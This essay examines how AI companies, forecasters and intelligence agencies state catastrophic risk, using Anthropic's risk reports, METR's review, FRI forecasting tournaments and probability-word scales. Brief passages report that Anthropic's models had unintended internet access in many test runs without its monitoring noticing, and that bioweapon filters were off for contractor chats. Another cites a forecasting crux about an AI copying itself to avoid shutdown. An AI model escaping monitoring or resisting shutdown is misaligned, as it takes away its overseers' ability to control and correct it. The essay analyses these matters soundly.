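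Most of the evidence came from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have meant a 1 percent chance or a 49 percent chance.

In Anthropic's staff survey on whether the model met the threshold, five people first gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed their answer to the lowest option. The fifth never answered directly because, Anthropic told METR, that person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic nonetheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR expected it to correct this. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though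 it had only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that staff could tell from the survey's title what their answers were for, and that a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR, the reviewer, recommended adding the option "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which it thought closer to "very low". The figure for the grade therefore came from METR rather than the company, and it applies to one capability, not to a catastrophe. METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

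METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field after months of public use. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, and METR hopes to remove that right from future agreements. Anthropic asked for no redactions and allowed a critical review to be published, but outsiders would not necessarily know if it had ever blocked one.

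The February rating is unclear. METR assessed the claim that the risk of an R&D catastrophe was "very low", but it also quoted a passage in which Anthropic considered the risks from automated R&D "low for the time being". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, treats the August grade of "low" as no change, but it would be a rise from "very low".

The August report was published without an outside review. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request one but had not, and thezvi thinks it should next time. He agreed with the "low" rating but disputed much of the reasoning. Anthropic argued in part that its monitoring would probably catch a model that repeatedly misbehaved. But its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic also listed eight routes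 to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely or manageable. He objects that even good answers to those eight reveal little about dangers Anthropic didn't think of.

### Thresholds that someone can check

The thresholds are easier to assess because each concerns what a model can do now. Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 |
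|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | "Conservatively treated" as reached |
| CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Not reached |
| Automated R&D | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Not reached |

None of the verdicts comes with a probability, but other people can test them. To reach the third verdict, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. An outsider with access to the company's records could dispute its answer, but would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra staff and computers.

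The tests behind the verdicts also produce numbers. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. For CB-2, the company relied heavily on experts who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and no expert gave it a 4. A rival laboratory could repeat these evaluations and get different scores, or get the same scores and disagree about whether they amount to "significant" help.

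Companies also use judgment when a score reaches a risk threshold. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people. Those are good reasons, but they also fit thezvi's expectation that every leading developer will find a way round a threshold when crossing it looks harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that falls short of the definition, but he would prefer them to honour a threshold even when it seems silly, since that is the point of agreeing on one beforehand.

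A threshold commits a company to more than a rating does. Because Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, it filters out dangerous answers in real time, controls who may bypass the filters, rewards people who find ways around them, and protects the models against theft. The misalignment rating doesn't trigger measures this specific. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use on the same day it repeated that misalignment risk was now "low".

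### "Cannot rule out" and "as a precaution"

"Conservatively treated as" and "as a precaution" describe a decision to act as if something were true, without claiming that it is. For example, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and it applies the safeguards anyway.

"Cannot rule out" is a claim about evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework defined that level roughly as a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Testers can try a model on such systems, although they may disagree about what counts as "many" and "well-defended".

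The probability implied by "cannot rule out" depends on how much proof OpenAI wanted before dismissing the possibility that a model was Critical. Suppose the company believed that missing a Critical model would be fifty times as bad as restricting a harmless one. It should then restrict any model with more than about a 2 percent chance of being Critical, and "cannot rule out" would cover everything from 2 percent to near certainty. A reader could defend taking the phrase to mean either "probably" or "just in case."

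The phrase was more useful than that range suggests because OpenAI acted on it. Axios reported that the company slowed Astra's release, a costly step that is some evidence it took the possibility seriously. OpenAI also settled the question quickly, announcing on 1 September, 25 days after the statement, that Astra had reached the Critical level. The announcement doesn't show that the August statement was a good forecast, since the statement would have been equally true if Astra had fallen short. OpenAI was also grading its own model, though a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that restricts what it can sell.

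### Fifty deaths and a "material" risk

Lawmakers have defined catastrophic AI harm in numbers but have described its likelihood in vague terms. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The act sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a court would have to decide. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of it. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

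There is a case for leaving the number out. American courts often judge what is unreasonable by a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person should take a precaution if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

If the loss would be $1 billion, a $10 million precaution is worth taking once the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent, and a $100 million precaution is worth taking once it exceeds 10 percent. A single percentage in the statute would therefore be too strict for some precautions and too lax for others.

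The same laws may still encourage companies to hedge. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had called a risk "negligible" would have trouble defending the word after an accident. Anthropic describes the remaining CB-1 risk as "low, but still not negligible", which would be very hard to prove false. A published estimate of 2 percent might well count as reasonable, but a lawyer could quote it as proof that the company knew the risk was material.

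Rules on selling shares also encourage vague wording. An American company that offers shares to the public has to list the main risks to its business in a prospectus. Investors can sue over a risk it left out but have little reason to sue over one that never happened, so the safest list is long and says only that things "could" happen. But in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. By that reasoning, an AI company whose models have already broken into other people's computers would be unwise to tell investors only that its models "could" do this.

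### The case for leaving out the figure

Companies have better reasons than fear of lawsuits to avoid giving a percentage. One is that the evidence is too thin to support it. Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident" about automated R&D than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. A figure such as 0.4 percent based on those tests would be a guess, but it would look like a measurement.

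Another argument against publishing figures is that they get repeated without their caveats. Hubinger had to clarify his 10 percent. A company that published "0.5 percent" with ten pages of assumptions could expect headlines to repeat the number and coverage to omit the assumptions. But verbal ratings get repeated without their caveats too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says most coverage of the August report led with the move from "very low" to "low", which it did not consider the most serious thing in the report.

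The companies' strongest argument against publishing percentages is probably a lapse at Anthropic. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026 those filters were not running on its contractors' chats with the models, and the company found out only afterwards. It then downgraded the verdict it had given on that risk in February. A percentage published in February would have missed the lapse just as the verbal verdict did, because nobody preparing the estimate knew about it. But because the verdict was verbal, readers of the August report can't tell whether the lapse doubled Anthropic's estimate of the risk or multiplied it by fifty.

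## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be scored at all

One reason for AI companies to leave percentages out of their risk reports is that the evidence is too thin to support them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about every published probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on these figures. They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, and they don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts, for example, the open release of AI models must justify this to the people who lose by it, and that a forecaster's opinion isn't a justification. They point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance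 of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence first.

### What could justify a figure

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Different choices of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

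Astronomers can use a tested theory to estimate the probability that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though none has done so. Thousands of small asteroids have hit the Earth, and the relation between their size and frequency gives an estimate of how often huge ones hit. Data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain than the astronomers', and the comparison has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

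That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might kill everyone by accident if it cooled the planet to make computers run better. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

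Forecasters might still ask to be trusted about AI catastrophe because they have a good record on other questions, as superforecasters do on geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an excellent record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecast about aliens. They add that overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score, and they illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F always announces the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Calling a one-in-a-million event 1 percent worsens G's Brier score by only about 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score.

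The figure of a trillion assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that luck far outweighs the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough to tell them apart. They score identically on events with true probabilities above 1 percent, so a tester could skip those and ask only about the remaining 800 or so rare events. That would be laborious, but it would detect the overestimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "empirically undetectable". It still wouldn't show that somebody who is good at forecasting rare floods and coups is also good at forecasting extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore rests mainly on the lack of a reference class for AI extinction.

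They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Some scoring rules also make it safer to aim high. Under the logarithmic rule, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

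Even a scoring rule that rewards honesty can produce a surprisingly high forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in a thousand or one in ten. Her best answer under such a rule is the average, about 3.4 percent, although she sees a two-in-three chance that the risk is 0.1 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value might better express what she believes. But an official who wants the expected number of deaths needs the average.

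### Whether words would do better

People misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather "cut the charade of quantification". They praise the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it.

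But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about justification applies to verbal estimates too. A minister who restricts open models because of a "serious risk" gives the public no better reason than one who cites 10 percent, and gives critics less to argue with. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions also depend on estimates of the risk. They write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk, and recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

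Numbers can also show a change that would be missed when people repeat the same phrase. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", and Jake Sullivan repeated the phrase in February. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast public events, the combined estimate was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent on the day Biden spoke, and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

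Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that published probabilities let someone entering the debate say they are much more or much less worried than the forecasters, which raises the question of why.

It is also debatable whether AI risk lacks a reference class or has too many. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several and got estimates from 5 to 60 percent for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. He called the exercise rough and non-academic. The twelvefold range suggests that the estimate depends mostly on which class is chosen, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

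Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that defining an event so that a forecast of it is easy to check can make the forecast less important. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

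### Nobody left to keep score, and warnings that work

Brier's rule rewards honesty because a forecaster has to allow for both outcomes. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will record the scores, so a forecast of extinction will only ever be scored if humanity survives. A forecaster who announced a probability $q$ of extinction will then get $q^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $q$ is 0. If she believes the probability is 10 percent but cares only about her recorded score, she should announce 0.

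Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about disasters that leave survivors. They can also use reciprocal scoring, which can be done before the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version in which highly accurate forecasters are split into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Forecasters then get a score within days, even on a question about 2100. The method assumes that forecasters can best predict a careful team's answer by thinking carefully about the question themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this holds for human extinction caused by AI, because there is little evidence to think about and forecasters can start from the medians of earlier tournaments.

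Forecasts are also hard to score when people act on them. Say an engineer thinks a dam has a 30 percent chance of failing this winter if the town leaves the reservoir full, and a 2 percent chance if the town lowers the water. The town will lower the water if she announces 10 percent or more. If she announces 30 percent, the town acts and the chance drops to 2 percent. If she announces 2 percent, the town does nothing and the chance is 30 percent. So no figure she publishes will be accurate. And if she says 30 percent and the dam holds, she scores 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0004 scored by a colleague who dismissed the danger and said 2 percent.

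She can solve the first problem by announcing both figures with their conditions. But the town can test only one of them this winter. If it lowers the water, nobody will find out whether 30 percent was right. With hundreds of dams, an investigator could compare the towns that acted with those that didn't, although the towns that acted probably had worse dams. There is only one humanity, so nobody can make that comparison for extinction.

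Forecasts that ignore how people would respond to a threat have problems too. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. Its chance of causing extinction is about zero only because somebody would act, so the low figure is no reason to stop preparing. For asteroids, and to some extent for the climate, forecasters can describe what would happen without prevention. The reader thought it hopeless to try this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, and no clear line separates ordinary development from prevention.

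Something like the dam problem has already affected AI forecasts. During a 2023 study, six participants who were worried about AI lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Three of them said the reason was that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. If they were right, their lower figures don't show that the earlier ones were too high.

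### "Between 1 and 20 percent"

Someone who finds the evidence too thin for a single figure can give a range instead. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If you have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four faces have stars, and the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. You might estimate 1/3 from the faces you have seen, but that single number would not show that you haven't seen the other three.

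By this account, two experts who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent may mean very different things. One may know everything relevant, so his Belief and Plausibility are both 25 percent. The other may know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. Lohn wants officials to ask each expert how probable a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence is for and against it.

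The extra questions would be useful, but combining the answers can give strange results. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If each means that the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it can be as low as 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give odd and varied results, and that his questions still ask people to "quantify the unknowable".

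Ranges are also harder to score. If a forecaster's evidence supports "between 1 and 20 percent", a tester could apply Brier's rule to the end of the range that gives the forecaster the better score, to the end that gives the worse score, or to the midpoint.

| Where the tester applies Brier's rule | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | What the forecaster is tempted to say |
|---|---|---|---|
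| Better end | 0.64 | 0.0001 | "0 to 100 percent", which scores 0 either way |
| Worse end | 0.98 | 0.04 | "10 percent", which scores 0.81 or 0.01 |
| Midpoint | 0.80 | 0.01 | Any range with the same midpoint |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by announcing what she believes. Brier's rule is strictly proper for single probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) that no rule that gives a single real number as the score is strictly proper for forecasts made of a lower and an upper probability.

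For a yes-or-no event, no scoring rule can reward honesty both in forecasters who believe a range, such as "1 to 20 percent", and in those who believe a single figure. Any rule assigns each possible announcement two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If some single figure does at least as well as the range in both cases, a forecaster who believes the range loses nothing by announcing that figure and hiding how little she knows. If no single figure does, then there is some probability at which a person who firmly believes it would expect a better score by announcing the range and pretending to know less.

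In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that one can't hold both that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that a set of probabilities is the right model of belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes a method that partly avoids the theorem's limit, but finds that the limit still applies to deterministic methods, which don't use randomness.

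A range can still be wrong, as when a forecaster says "between 10 and 20 percent" about each of a hundred unrelated events and 45 of them happen. But the theorem means that a score alone can't make her honest about the width. If the rule favours narrow ranges, she has a reason to hide her ignorance, and if it favours wide ones, she has a reason to exaggerate it. Someone has to judge from her evidence whether the range is the right width. Scoring every forecast as a single figure also pushes people with little evidence into the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

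### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to give the dispute a firmer basis by running a tournament from June to October 2022. According to FRI (2025), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better. FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030.

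The questions defined their disasters precisely. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median answers:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
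| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. In a population of eight billion, that means 240 million expected deaths by the experts' estimate and 30 million by the superforecasters'. When FRI asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both groups still gave AI the largest share.

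Four months of argument barely changed either side's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them. As support, they report that participants who were strongly worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those participants think AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than humans.

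The reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.24 percent among the top-scoring fifth of them, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters' overall scores were better than the experts' only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have talked to one another a great deal. So the scores may partly measure how well forecasters know each other.

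### Looking for events that would change minds

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

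Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse meant that annual world economic output stayed below $1 trillion, or world population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is exact, but nobody could confirm a collapse until a million years had passed.

The median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent at the start and 0.12 percent at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25 percent to 20 percent. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then searched for cruxes, meaning events, mostly due by 2030, that would change their forecasts if they happened. A forecaster's present probability of catastrophe, $P(U)$, should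 equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after learning whether the crux $C$ had happened:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with these figures:

| Forecaster | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance of the crux | If the crux happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
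| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The two rows describe different events. The concerned person's row describes good news, perhaps from research on making AI pursue intended goals, and the sceptic's row describes bad news, such as AI seeking power in a harmful way. The participants' highest-ranked cruxes differed in roughly this way, so settling one group's main doubts would often not change the other group's views.

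One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, or a group like it, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The formula helps explain why the change is small. If both people think the crux equally likely, the average gap afterwards equals the gap now, unless one answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. A crux can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is.

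The groups were much closer over a longer period and a broader set of disasters. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. Both groups also thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One participant thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

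Lohn points out that the two groups could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. If both had a Belief of 0.05 percent, the sceptics could reach their 0.1 percent by having a lot of evidence against one, and the concerned could reach 25 percent by having hardly any. He doesn't think this describes them, because the concerned relied on an argument of their own, that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. But nobody had asked the participants the questions that would show whether they agreed.

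### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
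| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How much this should shift trust towards the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. If they do, the probabilities can be multiplied, and the results are 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four tests reflect the same general progress in AI. If they are treated as a single event with the average probabilities, the ratio is only about 2.5, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by about 72 to 28.

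Both climate experts and superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The climate experts were more optimistic and less accurate, with a median 60 times the real amount, against 32 times for the superforecasters. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

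An earlier contest on AI produced the opposite ranking. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict scores on two difficult benchmarks. The best score on one reached 50.3 percent, higher than they had thought at all likely. Their predictions were too low again in his follow-up for 2023, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more. So it isn't clear that either group is reliably better at forecasting AI, though both have tended to underestimate its progress.

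FRI also runs a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It launched the panel in November 2025 and questions the same people roughly every month, which should show whether experts change their minds as AI improves, something a tournament lasting a few months can't show.

The forecasters' mistakes about AI progress matter to their forecasts of extinction only if they gave low figures because they expected slow progress, and that seems to have been a minor reason. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. Experts went from 2 to 6 percent under the same assumption, so the gap between the groups stayed wide. Participants in the 2023 project also found that progress in many AI capabilities was a poor crux.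 A superforecaster who badly underestimated the Olympiad result could reasonably raise his estimate several times over and still think extinction unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters were about as worried as less accurate ones. With only 38 results, a weak relation could have gone unnoticed. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Even if one group turns out to be mostly right about 2030, FRI considers it an open question how much that should increase trust in the group's figure for 2100.

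## Ways to make risk statements checkable, and what they cost

American intelligence analysts now have to choose their words for probability from a table much like the five-phrase one that Kent's colleagues laughed at. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the "Probability Yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and NATO has its own scale. The IPCC's climate scientists use the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

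### The same word on four scales

The figures are percentages. Some of the wording differs slightly between scales, such as "very likely" and "highly likely".

| Term | United States | Britain | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 95–99 | 95 to under 100 | No term | 99–100 |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95 | 80–90 | Above 90 | 90–100 |
| Likely | 55–80 | 55–75 | 60–90 | 66–100 |
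| About even | 45–55 | No term | 40–60 | 33–66 |
| Realistic possibility | No term | 40 to under 50 | No term | No term |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | 25–35 | 10–40 | 0–33 |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20 | 10–20 | Below 10 | 0–10 |
| Remote, or exceptionally unlikely | 1–5 | Above 0 to 5 | No term | 0–1 |

An American analyst would call a 42 percent chance "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", NATO would call it an "even chance", and the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". "Highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent on the British scale but less than 10 percent on NATO's, so a British officer who moves to NATO has to relearn the term.

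The scale British analysts use has no word for exactly even odds, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so "likely" correctly describes an event with a 99.9 percent chance, and a cautious author can always choose the weaker word.

None of the scales works well for very small chances. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance", and a NATO analyst would call both "highly unlikely". An American analyst could call 3 percent "remote" but would have no term for 0.38 percent, because the lowest band starts at 1 percent. The IPCC's scale separates the two, but its lowest term covers everything from one in a hundred to one in a trillion. For unlikely outcomes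 that would do great or irreversible harm, Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to give figures where they could.

According to Heard's review, Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that some of the American agencies' charts make no sense and encourage analysts to stay vague. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* quotes him describing the most recent guidelines as "sort of using numbers, sort of not".

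In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reproduce a 2015 chart from the Defense Intelligence Agency and count 34 terms for analysts to memorise. The chart places a group labelled "undetermined", which includes "possible", "unknown" and "unable to assess", between the words for "unlikely" and the words for "likely". An analyst who has no idea therefore seems to be giving a chance of about 50 percent. The agency told its staff that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages", although it had experimented with percentages in two of its main publications in 1976.

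The British government prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. But the yardstick defines "unlikely" as 25 to 35 percent, so an analyst who writes that range claims no more precision than one who uses the word as defined. The government also tried to match the terms' meanings to how an average reader would understand them. It seems to have failed with "realistic possibility", which the typical person in Kucharski's quiz put at 60 percent.

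ODNI's other rules are probably more useful than its list of words. Analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, which is roughly what a forecast needs to be scorable. They should explain whether a judgment has changed since the last report and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change it. They also shouldn't avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI company that followed these rules would have to state the period that a rating such as "very low" covers and list in advance the kinds of incident that would raise it to "low".

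The American, British and IPCC rules all separate confidence in a judgment from the likelihood of the event. This lets an analyst write that an attack is unlikely but the evidence is poor. It can also let the analyst report doubts about the argument only as low confidence, when they should be included in the probability, as with Anthropic's risk rating. Confidence is more useful as an indication of how much the estimate might change, which is part of what the British guidance means by it.

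In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an assessment before any discussion. This would have helped the Board of National Estimates in 1951, because Kent's colleagues would have discovered their disagreement within minutes. But such rules work only if people follow them, and Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, reports criticism that the IPCC's authors applied the framework inconsistently in their fifth assessment. The paper adds that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010.

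### Putting the number in the sentence

The participants in Mandel and Irwin's experiment saw NATO's scale moments before they read a forecast that used it. Those who read only the word still gave median figures close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". When asked for their best estimate, 40 percent of the word-only readers who had seen the full scale chose a figure inside NATO's range for that word. When the sentence included the range, with or without the word, 69 percent did.

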